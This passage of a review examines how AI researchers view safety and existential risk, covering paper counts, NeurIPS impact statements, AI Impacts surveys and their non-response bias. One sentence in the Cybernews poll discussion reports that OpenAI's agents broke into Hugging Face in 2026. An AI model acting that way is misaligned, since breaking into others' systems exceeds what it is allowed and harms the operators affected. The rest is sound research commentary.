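| Keywords for responsible AI (Stanford HAI) | NeurIPS 2025 | 8.0% |
| Safety, alignment or jailbreaks (PIRA Blog) | ICLR 2026 | 17.6% |

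The first and fourth rows describe the same conference in the same year. A journalist could accurately use the first to write that AI researchers ignore AGI, and the fourth, which amounts to about 420 papers, to write that responsible AI is a major subject at NeurIPS. ICLR's own subject areas would not resolve this difference, because one of them combines alignment, fairness, safety and privacy.

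None of these figures measures concern about existential risk. Researchers usually name a paper after its method or result, and a researcher who worries about AGI still has to choose a problem that fits into nine pages. The few titles that mention AGI may also come from sceptics. At ICML in 2025, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues presented *Stop Treating 'AGI' as the North-Star Goal of AI Research*, which a title search would count as interest in AGI.

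A count of safety papers has the opposite fault, because it doesn't show what researchers believe. Suppose two researchers each develop a way to stop jailbreaks. One fears that a future model will help somebody build a weapon, and the other works with a bank that doesn't want its chatbot to swear at customers. Their abstracts could be nearly identical. Silva and Oduro found that 37 per cent of safety abstracts did not describe any harm, so even a careful reader often couldn't tell which concern was behind the work. Many researchers also say in surveys that they want much more safety work, but may never write a paper on it themselves.

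Safety papers from Chinese organisations are increasing faster than those from American ones. For 2019 to 2024, ETO's *AI safety* lists 11,829 safety articles with an author at an American organisation and 6,772 with an author at a Chinese one, but the Chinese number grew by 365 per cent over the period and the American by 66 per cent. Stanford HAI reports that the United States led China in responsible AI papers at the six conferences by 788 to 322 in 2024, and that China led by 812 to 394 in 2025. The American total fell by exactly half in one year, so the compilers may have changed how they assign papers to countries. The shift towards China still agrees with ETO's figures, and it means that opinion studies limited to American researchers leave out a growing share of the people who write these papers.

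### Safety authors and ethics authors

Roytburg and Miller counted papers to study whether safety researchers and ethics researchers write papers together. They began with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, excluding the 2025 papers from NeurIPS and ICML. They searched these for 114 safety terms, such as "reward hacking" and "loss of control", and 102 ethics terms, such as "algorithmic bias" and "informed consent".

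In a trial on 225 hand-labelled papers, the search found 91 per cent of the safety papers and 80 per cent of the ethics papers, but it also included about half of the papers that did not belong. A language model therefore checked every match, which left 6,442 papers. By their wording, 2,874 were purely about safety, 2,959 purely about ethics, and 609 mixed.

Roytburg and Miller then mapped collaborations among the 4,564 people who had written at least two of the papers. They describe a schism between safety and ethics, with 83.1 per cent of collaborations staying within one field or the other, more than in comparison networks where they had shuffled the labels at random.

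The separation between safety and ethics is real, but it looks less severe in the paper's own numbers than the word suggests. Just over half of the 4,564 authors had used terms from both lists. The figures of 73.5 per cent for safety and 68.2 per cent for ethics combine to exactly 83.1 per cent if there are only two groups, so the calculation seems to leave out the mixed authors, who are the most likely to work on both sides.

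There is even weaker evidence that the connection between safety and ethics researchers is fragile. The best-connected 1 per cent of authors lie on 58 per cent of the shortest co-author chains between a safety researcher and an ethics researcher. The figure was 52.9 per cent when the labels were randomly shuffled, so most of this dependence arises because a few AI researchers have very many co-authors. Ethics researchers were also slightly less likely to be within five co-authorship links of one another (15 per cent of pairs) than of a safety researcher (16.9 per cent).

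Roytburg and Miller trace the division to two complaints. Some ethics researchers say that safety research diverts money, talent and attention from people whom AI already harms to disasters that may never happen. Some engineers reply that calls for justice or inclusion are too general to build into a system. In Silva and Oduro's counts, ethics kept its share of papers while safety's share rose about thirteenfold, and a growing proportion of ethics papers appeared at the large general conferences. These counts don't support the first complaint, but safety may still have displaced ethics in funding or politics, which a count of papers cannot measure.

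Silva and Oduro mainly argue that safety researchers decide whose suffering counts as a catastrophe and leave Black people out. Of the 2,182 safety papers, 8 mention race and none names a Black community. They concede that this is partly because most work on social bias counts as ethics under the definitions used.

Better evidence comes from papers on safety measures that themselves cause harm. Several authors found that filters for toxic language, or training meant to align a model, disadvantaged speakers of African American English, and they described this as an ethics problem. Of the 254 papers focused on race, only 3 used safety terms for the harm in their abstracts. Silva and Oduro would dispute the view that good research on discrimination is just as useful under another name, because company safety frameworks mostly set limits for weapons, cyber attacks and loss of control, so a harm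 that researchers classify as an ethics problem seldom obliges a company to stop anything.

### The impact statements of 2020

Authors rarely discussed harm before anyone asked them to. For *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2022), Birhane, Kalluri, Card and colleagues read 100 highly cited papers from NeurIPS and ICML in 2008–09 and 2018–19, and recorded the merits that authors claimed for their work. The most common were performance, generalisation to new data, quantitative evidence, efficiency, building on earlier work, and novelty. Only 15 per cent of the papers explained how the project met a need in society, and 1 per cent discussed possible negative effects.

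These results describe what the field rewarded before 2020. Highly cited papers are not typical, and a researcher may have worried about misuse without thinking a conference paper was the place to discuss it. Reviewers did not ask for such discussion, and space was limited.

NeurIPS required every paper for its 2020 meeting to include a broader impact statement on the ethical aspects of the work and its possible consequences for society, both good and bad. If the work was purely theoretical, an author could simply state that it had no foreseeable consequences. A poor statement alone was not enough to get a paper rejected.

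Researchers objected that their training did not equip them to predict social effects, and that any prediction about a new optimisation proof would be guesswork. Others pointed out that the same reviewers read the statement and decided on the paper, so an author had little to gain from describing a serious danger frankly. Researchers also wrote the statement at the end of the project, when it was too late to choose a different project.

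The first two objections are strongest for theory papers and weak for a paper on, say, recognising faces in a crowd. The point about incentives applies to every paper, and it affects how far we can trust the statements as evidence. An author who wrote about privacy may have been worried about it, or may only have needed something respectable to fill a required section before the deadline.

*Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) analysed a sample of 300 statements, about one in six. It identified recurring themes and noted whether authors described consequences as good or bad, and how specific and certain they were. The subjects included bias, privacy, jobs and the environment, as well as technical ones such as efficiency and robustness. Some authors also recommended ways to reduce the harm.

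Most of these subjects belong to AI ethics as the term is used here. This is to be expected, because authors were asked about the effects of a particular piece of work, and a single paper is unlikely to cause human extinction. Their answers are not evidence that they had considered existential risk and dismissed it. Reading for themes also shows the range of what people wrote better than it shows how common each view was.

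*AI Ethics Statements* (2021) covers all 1,898 statements and adds data on where each author worked and in what kind of organisation. It examines how seriously authors took the task and how willing they were to discuss harms as well as benefits, comparing the results by subject area, by country, and between universities and companies. It recommends that conferences give authors a reason to be candid, explain what a good statement contains, and discuss the policy openly. All three recommendations respond to the objections raised in 2020.

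### From statement to checklist

NeurIPS dropped the compulsory impact statement after one year. In 2021 it introduced a checklist on responsible research. One question was whether the authors had discussed any potential negative effects on society. They could answer yes, no or not applicable, and an honest "no" was acceptable. The checklist also covered limitations, reproducibility and the treatment of human participants.

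The checklist was easier for authors who had nothing to say, and it made effects on society one of the things a careful researcher checks. It also ended a useful source of evidence. Social scientists could compare the 1,898 statements because they all responded to the same request. A ticked box shows only that the authors think they covered the point somewhere in the paper.

By 2025, authors also had to answer whether they discussed both positive and negative effects, and whether they described safeguards for any data or model with a high risk of misuse. According to the instructions, much research is foundational, but authors should point out a harmful use if there is a direct path to one. This answers the theorists' objection but leaves authors to judge how direct the path must be.

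Alongside these forms, NeurIPS developed an ethics review process. In 2020 it began sending papers that worried the technical reviewers to people with expertise in ethics. Ethics reviewers in 2026 can only comment, so the process mainly gets authors to add a warning, obtain consent or withhold a dangerous file. It is a poor guide to researchers' opinions on safety, because a reviewer can flag a paper for using private photographs without having any view about advanced AI.

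ICML has required an impact statement since 2024. But it gives authors a ready-made sentence for ordinary cases, to the effect that the work may have many consequences and none needs special mention. Thousands of statements use that sentence, so anyone studying them will have to filter it out first.

Silva and Oduro's count of abstracts gives some idea of how often authors now mention harm without being asked. From 2020 to 2025, 78 per cent of ethics abstracts mentioned harm to people or social groups in at least one sentence, compared with 11 per cent of safety abstracts. The safety share hardly changed as the field grew. The comparison is somewhat unfair to safety researchers, because the coding rules did not count abstracts that mentioned only catastrophic risk or "harmful content" in general. Even so, the difference in habits is large. Safety authors tend to describe what the model does,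 such as producing a harmful output, while ethics authors describe who suffers from it.

### Position papers

Researchers who want to argue about these subjects no longer have to do it in an impact statement, because ICML opened a track for position papers in 2024 and NeurIPS followed in 2025. The paper against treating AGI as the field's main goal appeared in ICML's track, as did *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer et al., 2024). Companies train models on the judgements of many people who disagree, and Conitzer and colleagues argue that the theory of voting and collective decisions should guide how developers combine those judgements. Under the ordinary rules, reviewers might have asked for experiments in both papers.

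The NeurIPS position paper track had about 970 submissions in 2026. The chairs' account of that year's screening does not divide them by subject, so the number of safety papers cannot be compared with the counts above. Language models wrote much of the text, which makes position papers a less reliable record of what researchers think. NeurIPS (2026) used the Pangram detector, which divides a paper into stretches of 250 to 350 words and judges each one. In 28 per cent of the submissions, it flagged every stretch as machine-written, compared with 8 per cent of the 2025 papers that the chairs checked. It flagged none in a set of papers from 2022, before ChatGPT was released.

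The result depends heavily on the length of the stretches. When they were about 100 words long, the detector flagged all of them in only 2 per cent of submissions. The chairs used these shorter stretches for their decisions, to lower the risk of accusing someone who had only had a few sentences polished.

They gave two reasons for requiring human writing. Machine-written prose can drift from what the authors meant, and reviewers then have to check it. The first reason matters more for studying researchers' opinions. A researcher who asks a chatbot for 5,000 words on why alignment is urgent, or why it is a distraction, may agree with most of the text, but a reader can't be sure which parts the researcher would have thought to write.

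## Repeated surveys of conference authors, 2016 to 2024

In 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, AI Impacts, a research project in Berkeley led by Katja Grace, asked researchers who had published at AI conferences what they thought about the future of AI. It kept most of the questions the same, which makes its Expert Survey on Progress in AI the best record of how opinion in the field has changed.

### Who answered

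AI Impacts and its collaborators sent the first two surveys to people who had recently published at NeurIPS or ICML (AI Impacts, *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2022). In 2023 they added ICLR, AAAI, IJCAI and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, and got almost four times as many respondents. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) found that the extra venues had no notable effect on opinion, so the results for 2022 and 2023 are fairly comparable.

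The fourth survey went out in December 2024 to people who had published at the same six venues in 2023. AI Impacts announced the results 21 months later, in September 2026, as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian financial news site, reports that AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 replies. It then removed nearly a quarter of the respondents, whom it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580.

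| Survey | Venues | Respondents | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | NIPS and ICML | 352 | 21% |
| 2022 | NeurIPS and ICML | 738 | 17% |
| 2023 | Six venues | 2,778 | 15% |
| 2024 | The same six | 1,580 | 10% |

Each survey drew on a new list of recent authors, so turnover in the field can also change the results. To keep the survey short, AI Impacts put most questions to a random subset of respondents, so a result is often based on far fewer answers than the total in the table. The 2024 sample probably contains too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at these venues.

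The main results are as follows.

| Question | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year with a 50% chance of HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 | 2042 |
| Society should prioritise safety research more | 47% | 69% | 70% | 72% |
| Chance that HLMI turns out extremely badly | median 5% | median 5%, mean 14% | median 5%, mean 9% | – |
| Chance that AI causes extinction or something similar | – | median 5% | median 5%, mean 16.2% | median 10%, mean 18.3% |

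AI Impacts introduced the extinction question in 2022, and press accounts of the 2024 survey focus on it. Only figures in the same row can be compared across years. The 9 per cent from 2023 and the 18.3 per cent from 2024 come from different questions, so they don't show that fear doubled in a year.

### When machines could do every task

AI Impacts defines high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents judge only whether this is feasible, not whether anyone has put it into use, and they assume that science continues without major disruption.

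Each date in the table is the year in which the average of all respondents' forecasts reaches 50 per cent. Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fit a smooth curve through each person's three points, then average the curves. For the 2022 survey they first published 2059, which is still quoted, and later revised it to 2060 after small changes to their code and data cleaning.

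Respondents in 2016 gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) within 45 years. By the 2024 survey, that had fallen to 18 years. The forecast date hardly changed in the six years after 2016, then moved 13 years earlier between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, a period that included the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. It moved another five years earlier in the 2024 survey.

Forecasts for specific tasks moved much less. The 2022 and 2023 surveys shared 32 questions about particular achievements, such as folding laundry or writing a hit song. On average, the expected dates moved one year earlier, though 11 of the 32 moved later. This is partly because respondents already expected most of the tasks within about ten years, so most dates could not have moved 13 years earlier. Still, researchers seem to have changed their general expectations of AI more than their forecasts for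 particular tasks.

A change in who answers could also move the date, but by too little to explain much of the shift. Respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than other respondents, and Asian universities produce a growing share of the field's papers. But if the share of respondents with Asian first degrees had risen by ten percentage points in a year, the average date would have moved only about one year earlier.

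### How the format changes the date

Grace and colleagues asked about timing in two formats. Half of the respondents received fixed probabilities (10, 50 and 90 per cent) and estimated the number of years until each was reached. The other half received fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years, and estimated the probability that machines would reach the milestone within each period. Both formats collect the same information, so they should give about the same date.

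In 2023, respondents who supplied years gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 17 years, while those who supplied probabilities gave it a 50% chance within 34. AI Impacts had found the same pattern in its earlier surveys. One possible cause is that the second group was shown a list of time spans ending at 50 years, which makes a long wait seem normal, but Grace and colleagues do not know which format is more accurate. They weight the two equally, so the headline date of 2047 combines two estimates that differ only because of the question format.

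A larger gap appears when AI Impacts asks about jobs instead of tasks. It defines full automation of labour as the point at which machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than people. In 2023 respondents put this at 2116, 69 years after their date for HLMI, even though a machine that can do every task would seem able to do every job. The gap was still 56 years in 2024, when they put HLMI at 2042 and full automation at 2098.

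Grace and colleagues cannot explain the difference, but they suggest several possible causes. Before the question about automating all jobs, respondents estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and named an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about a real surgeon may make people more cautious than thinking about "every task". Some respondents may also have pictured physical work only in the question about jobs, or estimated when machines would be adopted rather than when they would be feasible. The question about jobs also did not include an instruction to assume that science would continue undisturbed.

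*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 review, lists such effects among the main weaknesses of expert surveys, but counts the respondents' first-hand knowledge of the technical work as a strength. Grace and colleagues claim only that their respondents have this knowledge, and point out that they are experts in AI research rather than in forecasting.

The trend is more reliable than any single date because AI Impacts used both question formats each time. In 2023, even the format that produced later dates gave a wait of 34 years, shorter than the 37 years that Grace and colleagues give for both formats combined in 2022. Researchers therefore came to expect HLMI sooner, but "2047" and "2116" are both real results from the same survey, and a writer can cite whichever supports their argument.

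### The chance of an extremely bad outcome

Newspapers often cite these surveys for researchers' "p(doom)", an informal term for the probability a person assigns to AI causing an existential catastrophe. The figures come from two kinds of question.

In one, respondents assume that HLMI will exist at some point and divide 100 per cent among five long-run outcomes for humanity. The worst is "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the 2016 survey, gives these median answers:

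- extremely good, 20 per cent;
- good on balance, 25 per cent;
- neutral, 20 per cent;
- bad on balance, 10 per cent;
- extremely bad, 5 per cent.

The figures add up to 80 rather than 100 because each is a separate median. The last figure was still 5 per cent in 2022 and 2023. The mean fell from 14 to 9 per cent over the same period, which can happen when fewer people give very high answers but the median answer stays the same.

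Many respondents were optimistic about AI but also feared a disaster, so dividing researchers into "doomers" and optimists would misclassify many of them. In 2023, 68 per cent of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists gave at least a 5 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. Among the pessimists, 59 per cent gave at least a 5 per cent chance to an extremely good outcome.

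The other kind of question asks directly for the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 people answered it in 2023, with a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent. The same survey produced mean answers of 9 and 16 per cent to two questions about roughly the same disaster. Some of the difference arises because severe disempowerment is a broader category than extinction. The format may account for more, because respondents dividing 100 per cent among five outcomes have to leave room for the good ones, while those asked about a single catastrophe can give any number.

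AI Impacts also asked other respondents narrower versions of the extinction question. One covered only the next 100 years, and another covered only disasters caused by people's inability to control advanced AI. The median answer to the version about control was 10 per cent, twice the median for AI causing extinction or disempowerment in any way. The two medians are inconsistent as probabilities, because the general question already includes disasters caused by loss of control. Different people answered the two versions, so no individual contradicted themselves, but mentioning a specific cause seems to have made the disaster easier to imagine. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz had such problems in mind when he gave his commentary, *AI Impacts Survey*, the heading "A Very Large Survey Full of Contradictions".

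Critics also complained that only some respondents had received the extinction question. In its *FAQ* on the survey's methods, AI Impacts replies that everyone who completed the survey answered two questions about outcomes of this kind. The four wordings used in 2023 all had medians of 5 or 10 per cent. These medians are good evidence that the typical respondent doesn't think the risk is close to zero or close to certain, but they aren't precise enough to distinguish 5 per cent from 10, which is the size of the change reported for 2024.

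In the 2024 survey the median answer to the general extinction question doubled from 5 to 10 per cent, while the mean rose only from 16.2 to 18.3 per cent. The doubling looks large mostly because people answer in round numbers. Few respondents write 7 per cent, so the median tends to stay at 5 until half of them choose 10 or more, and then it jumps. In 2023 between 37.8 and 51.4 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance, depending on the question's wording. In 2024 the figure was 51 per cent for the three versions of the extinction question together. Concern probably increased, but the mean shows the size of the increase better than the median does.

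A quarter of the 2024 respondents put the probability of human extinction from AI at 1 per cent or below, and a quarter put it at 25 per cent or above. Hanania argues in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that this leaves outsiders with no expert consensus to follow. He is right about the probability, but the respondents are less divided on whether the risk is worth any effort to reduce, because even a 1 per cent chance of extinction would be very high by the standards of any other industry.

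Respondents were more worried about what people might do with AI. In the 2024 survey, they rated how much concern various scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. The shares who chose "substantial" or "extreme" concern, as Portfolio reports them, were:

| Scenario | Share |
|---|---|
| AI makes it easy to spread false information, such as deepfakes | 83% |
| Large-scale manipulation of public opinion | 77% |
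| Dangerous groups obtain powerful tools such as engineered viruses; authoritarian control; worse inequality | 69% to 72% |
| A powerful AI system with badly set goals | 46% |
| AI causes a catastrophe | 43% |

Almost half of the respondents worried a great deal about the scenario closest to alignment, but it came well behind deepfakes. These ratings combine how likely a scenario is with how bad it would be, and each respondent decided how to weigh the two.

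### Alignment and safety research

AI Impacts introduces alignment with an argument by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. Russell argues that a very capable system with an incomplete objective will often push whatever the objective leaves out to an extreme. Respondents then say whether this is an important problem, how hard it is, and how valuable it is to work on now.

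In 2023, most respondents called the alignment problem "very important" (41 per cent) or put it among the most important problems in the field (13 per cent). Most also thought it was harder (36 per cent) or much harder (21 per cent) than other problems in AI. But respondents did not generally think it was more valuable to work on alignment today than on other problems.

These answers are compatible. A researcher can call alignment important in a survey without believing that they or their students should switch to it. They may expect alignment to matter enormously but think nobody can make much progress on it until the systems in question exist, or they may think medical AI matters as much.

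Respondents were less concerned in 2016, when 39 per cent called the problem very important or among the most important, and 33 per cent thought it harder or much harder than other problems. Only 29 per cent thought the argument for an intelligence explosion was likely to be broadly correct, while half thought it unlikely. The AAAI panel had described similar scepticism seven years earlier.

Support for safety research rose even more. AI Impacts defines this as research that mainly aims to reduce the potential risks of AI rather than make AI more capable, and asks whether society should give it more or less priority than it does now. The share who answered "more" or "much more" rose from 47 per cent in 2016 to 69 per cent in 2022 and has barely changed since. The rise from 70 per cent in 2023 to 72 per cent in 2024 is small enough to be chance, even if every respondent had received the question.

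Researchers compare the amount of safety research they want with the amount at the time, so a flat line here doesn't mean they want the same amount as before. Safety papers had multiplied since 2020, so respondents who asked for more in 2024 wanted a much larger total than those who asked for more in earlier surveys. Or they may have had no amount in mind, and answered as most people would if asked whether roads should be safer.

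In 2019, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 524 NeurIPS and ICML authors for *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). They found that 68 per cent wanted AI safety prioritised more than it was at the time, and compared this with 47 per cent in 2016. Taken at face value, these figures mean that almost all of the change in opinion between 2016 and 2022 had happened by 2019, three years before ChatGPT.

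The comparison is weaker than it looks because Zhang and colleagues defined AI safety more broadly, as making systems "more robust, more trustworthy, and better at behaving in accordance with the operator's intentions". A researcher who wants an image classifier to work in fog could support that, but might not support the research described in 2016, since better performance in fog is an improvement in capability. AI Impacts also warns that Zhang and colleagues reworded many of its questions. Some of the 21-point difference is therefore due to the wording, but measuring how much would require giving each definition to a random half of the same group.

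In its 2022 survey, AI Impacts returned to its own earlier wording and got 69 per cent, so the new definition alone does not explain the increase since 2016. The increase could have happened at any time in those six years.

### Faster or slower

In 2023 AI Impacts asked respondents what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, assuming any change in speed affected all projects equally. Their answers were split almost evenly.

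| Preferred pace | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Slower | 34.7% | 34% |
| Current speed | 26.9% | 29% |
| Faster | 38.4% | 34% |

In the 2023 survey, about 38 per cent of respondents wanted faster progress, about 35 per cent wanted slower progress, and about 27 per cent wanted neither. Both sides of the debate about slowing down can therefore cite a majority, since most respondents did not want faster progress and most did not want slower progress. More respondents chose "much faster" (15.6 per cent) than "much slower" (4.8 per cent).

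Views on how fast AI should progress changed less in 2024 than the higher estimates of risk might suggest. The share who wanted slower progress stayed at about a third, but "much slower" rose from 5 to 9 per cent, so some of those who already wanted a slowdown seem to have come to want a greater one. The fall in support for faster progress is less certain. The published figures for 2024 add up to only 97 per cent, a gap too large to be explained by rounding, and if the missing three points belong in the last row, there was almost no fall.

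The question assumes that all projects slow down together, which removes the common objection that careful developers would stop while careless ones carried on. A researcher could therefore answer "slower" and still oppose a pause by one company or one country. Someone could also answer "faster" because they want better medicines sooner, while still wanting strict rules on what companies release. The answers measure a preference about speed and are a poor guide to support for any actual law.

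"Current speed" also means something different in each survey. A researcher who wants AI to advance at its 2023 speed should ask for slower progress in any later year when it advances faster.

Two press reports from late 2026 suggest that opinion may have moved since. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes an online poll by the publication Cybernews, in which almost 40 per cent of 103 researchers wanted to slow development of the most advanced systems. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reports that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping such development. These could be the same poll, since Sandle's figure is higher but also includes researchers who wanted to stop, whom Playtech's leaves out.

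With 103 respondents, a result of 40 per cent has a margin of error of nearly ten points either way, so it is consistent with the 34 per cent found in 2024. Cybernews also accepted people who had only contributed to preprints, and it asked about advanced systems rather than AI progress as a whole. The poll took place from 1 to 9 October 2026, less than three months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The break-in probably changed some people's minds, but a poll of this size can't show how many.

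### The people who did not reply

About 85 per cent of the people AI Impacts invited to its 2023 survey did not respond. If their views differed from those of the people who did, the results have non-response bias. For an average answer, the error would be about 85 per cent of the difference between the two groups' averages.

Suppose AI Impacts invites 100 researchers, 15 respond, and 70 per cent of those want more priority for safety research. The share of all 100 who agree could be anywhere from 10.5 per cent, if none of the 85 non-respondents agree, to 95.5 per cent, if all of them do. The same calculation for each survey gives the following limits.

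| Survey | Response rate | Agreement among respondents | Possible agreement among everyone invited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 21% | 47% | 9.9% to 88.9% |
| 2022 | 17% | 69% | 11.7% to 94.7% |
| 2023 | 15% | 70% | 10.5% to 95.5% |
| 2024 | 10% | 72% | 7.2% to 97.2% |

The true figures are very unlikely to be near these limits. It is more useful to calculate how far nonrespondents would have to differ from respondents to overturn the result. In 2023 the majority for more safety research would disappear if fewer than 46.5 per cent of nonrespondents supported it, a share more than 23 percentage points lower than among respondents. That is a big difference for people in the same profession, but it is possible on a subject that some of them find compelling and others find silly.

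The results on extinction are more vulnerable to non-response bias. If exactly half of the respondents put the risk at 5 per cent or more, the share among everyone invited could be anywhere from 7.5 to 92.5 per cent, and a small difference between respondents and non-respondents would be enough to bring the median below 5 per cent. The median respondent gave 5 per cent, but it is an inference that the median AI researcher would do the same.

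In the journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace and colleagues report that they took significant steps to minimise and measure this bias. They found that most groups of researchers had responded at similar rates, which is evidence against some kinds of distortion. For example, the results are unlikely to mainly reflect the opinions of one region or of very junior authors.

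This check doesn't answer the critics' main objection. When Grace (2024) presented the results on a discussion forum in *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a commenter called lilly replied that many AI researchers are not very concerned about AI risk. These researchers may never have opened the survey, and would have answered differently if they had. Similar response rates across countries or career stages can't rule this out, because two professors of the same age in the same department may have opposite views about AI risk. Lilly credited Grace and colleagues with trying to reduce the problem, but did not think a 15 per cent response rate could support much.

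Self-selection can strongly affect the answers, as a public event on AI risk at Harvard University shows. Before the event, the organisers asked the audience a slightly altered version of the extinction question. The mean answer was 50.5 per cent, three times the mean among the AI researchers surveyed in 2023, and the median fell between 40 and 60 per cent. Self-selection explains only part of the difference, because the audience were not AI researchers as a group and more than two years had passed. An email survey about the future of AI will attract a less extreme group than an evening about its dangers, but lilly's worry is about a weaker form of the same self-selection.

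*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* raises the possibility that expert surveys are also biased in another direction, with too many respondents who are optimistic about what the field can achieve. This would make the HLMI dates too early, but its effect on the risk estimates is harder to guess. People who expect powerful AI soon include both its strongest supporters and those most afraid of it, and both groups have more reason to respond than people who find the subject premature.

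A better test would be to choose a few hundred people who ignored the first invitation and try much harder to reach them, with telephone calls and a larger payment. If their answers matched those of the original respondents, the low response rate would matter much less.

Non-response distorts comparisons between years less, as long as the same sort of people stay silent each time. The falling response rate makes that assumption doubtful. Suppose opinion stayed fixed after 2023, but the response rate fell from 15 to 10 per cent because some people stopped answering. If 66 per cent of those lost respondents had wanted more safety research, support among the remaining ones would be 72 per cent, the same as the 2024 figure. A slight difference between the two groups could therefore account for the whole of that small rise.

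The same explanation cannot account for all of the earlier, larger rise in support for more safety research. The response rate fell from 21 per cent in 2016 to 17 per cent in 2022. Even if every lost respondent had opposed more safety research, support among the rest would have risen from 47 to only 58 per cent, but AI Impacts found 69 per cent. The remaining 11 points must have come from people changing their minds, newcomers with different views, or a change in which kinds of researcher respond.

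## Surveys that asked why researchers disagree about risk

The AI Impacts surveys found wide disagreement about the chance of human extinction from AI, but did not explain it. Researchers with similar training could disagree widely about risk for at least four reasons. They may disagree about how capable AI will become. Some may imagine a tool that does what people tell it, while others imagine an agent with its own goals. Some may know the research on AI safety better than others. Or they may mostly agree about the dangers but disagree about which ones deserve attention now. Several smaller surveys asked about these reasons directly.

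### Forecasts of what AI will be able to do

Someone who thinks AGI is centuries away has little reason to fear it. AAAI (2025) surveyed its community for a presidential panel on the future of AI research and received 475 replies, two-thirds from academics and about a fifth from company researchers. Seventy-six per cent of respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

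About 70 per cent of respondents opposed halting AGI research until full safety mechanisms exist, according to The Decoder. RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI* (2025) reports that this majority included people who thought nobody could enforce a halt, so not all of them necessarily think the research is safe. 77 per cent of respondents preferred designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits over pursuing AGI directly.

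These results may come from far fewer than 475 people, because respondents chose which topics to answer questions about. Just over half answered the questions on reasoning, and 31 per cent answered those on robots and other embodied AI. Most of the percentages in the ethics and safety chapter are consistent with 160 respondents.

Researchers can also doubt scaling and still worry about AI. TechSpot reports that Stuart Russell, who co-chaired the ethics and safety chapter and is one of the best-known researchers worried about AI, called the vast investments in scaling misplaced. He can hold both views because a different method might still produce AGI.

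The respondents were also judging older systems. AAAI's report lists ARC-AGI among the benchmarks meant to measure general ability. On the newest version, ARC-AGI-3, the best score at its release in March 2026 was below 1 per cent. By September, the ARC Prize Foundation had scored OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 62.7 per cent, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The 76 per cent could still be right, since a model can do well on a benchmark without being AGI, and developers have changed their training methods as well as adding scale. But any doubts about current approaches that were based on the mistakes of 2024 models are worth checking against newer ones.

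Researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds systems to handle human language, had similar doubts before ChatGPT. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) surveyed them in May and June 2022. It analysed answers from 327 people who had written at least two recent papers for the field's main association, about 5 per cent of those eligible. More than a third had heard about the survey on Twitter, and Americans were overrepresented.

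Only 17 per cent agreed that scaled-up versions of existing techniques could solve practically any important problem in NLP this century. Half thought that some important problems would require explicit representations of language structure, based on linguistic theory. The second view looked much weaker within a year, as chatbots built without such representations were being used for many of the field's standard tasks.

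Michael and colleagues also asked respondents to predict how many of their peers would agree with each statement. On average, respondents expected 47 per cent to believe in scaling, almost three times the true figure and the largest error in the survey. Online discussion had probably made enthusiasm for scaling look more common than it was. Respondents were much more accurate about AGI, expecting a roughly even split when 58 per cent said that understanding AGI and its risks should be a significant priority for NLP researchers. Researchers can therefore judge opinion in their field accurately on one question and badly on a closely related one.

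In the same survey, 36 per cent of respondents thought it plausible that decisions made by AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. Some who disagreed commented that they would have agreed if the comparison had been less extreme. Others objected that AI doesn't make decisions, because people choose how to train and use it.

Forecasts do predict concern to some extent, according to a much larger survey from University College London (UCL). In the summer of 2024, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues emailed 99,516 people who had posted AI papers on the preprint server arXiv, and they analysed 4,260 responses in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026). Of the respondents, 51 per cent agreed that AGI was inevitable and 24 per cent disagreed. Among those who thought it inevitable, 5 per cent named existential risk or alignment as their main worry,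 compared with 1 per cent of those who did not. Those who did not think it inevitable worried more about hype (10 per cent against 2).

But those who considered AGI inevitable were also much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. Expecting AGI can make one researcher want to slow down and another want to speed up, so they must also differ about what AGI would do.

### Tool or agent

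Field (2025) looked for that further difference in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*. He emailed about 1,090 people, most of whom had written papers for NeurIPS, and received 111 responses. He also wrote to around 100 doctoral students, about 20 LinkedIn contacts and safety researchers from the ERA:AI fellowship in Cambridge, which funded the study. He defined AGI as AI that is better than the best human scientists at scientific and technical research.

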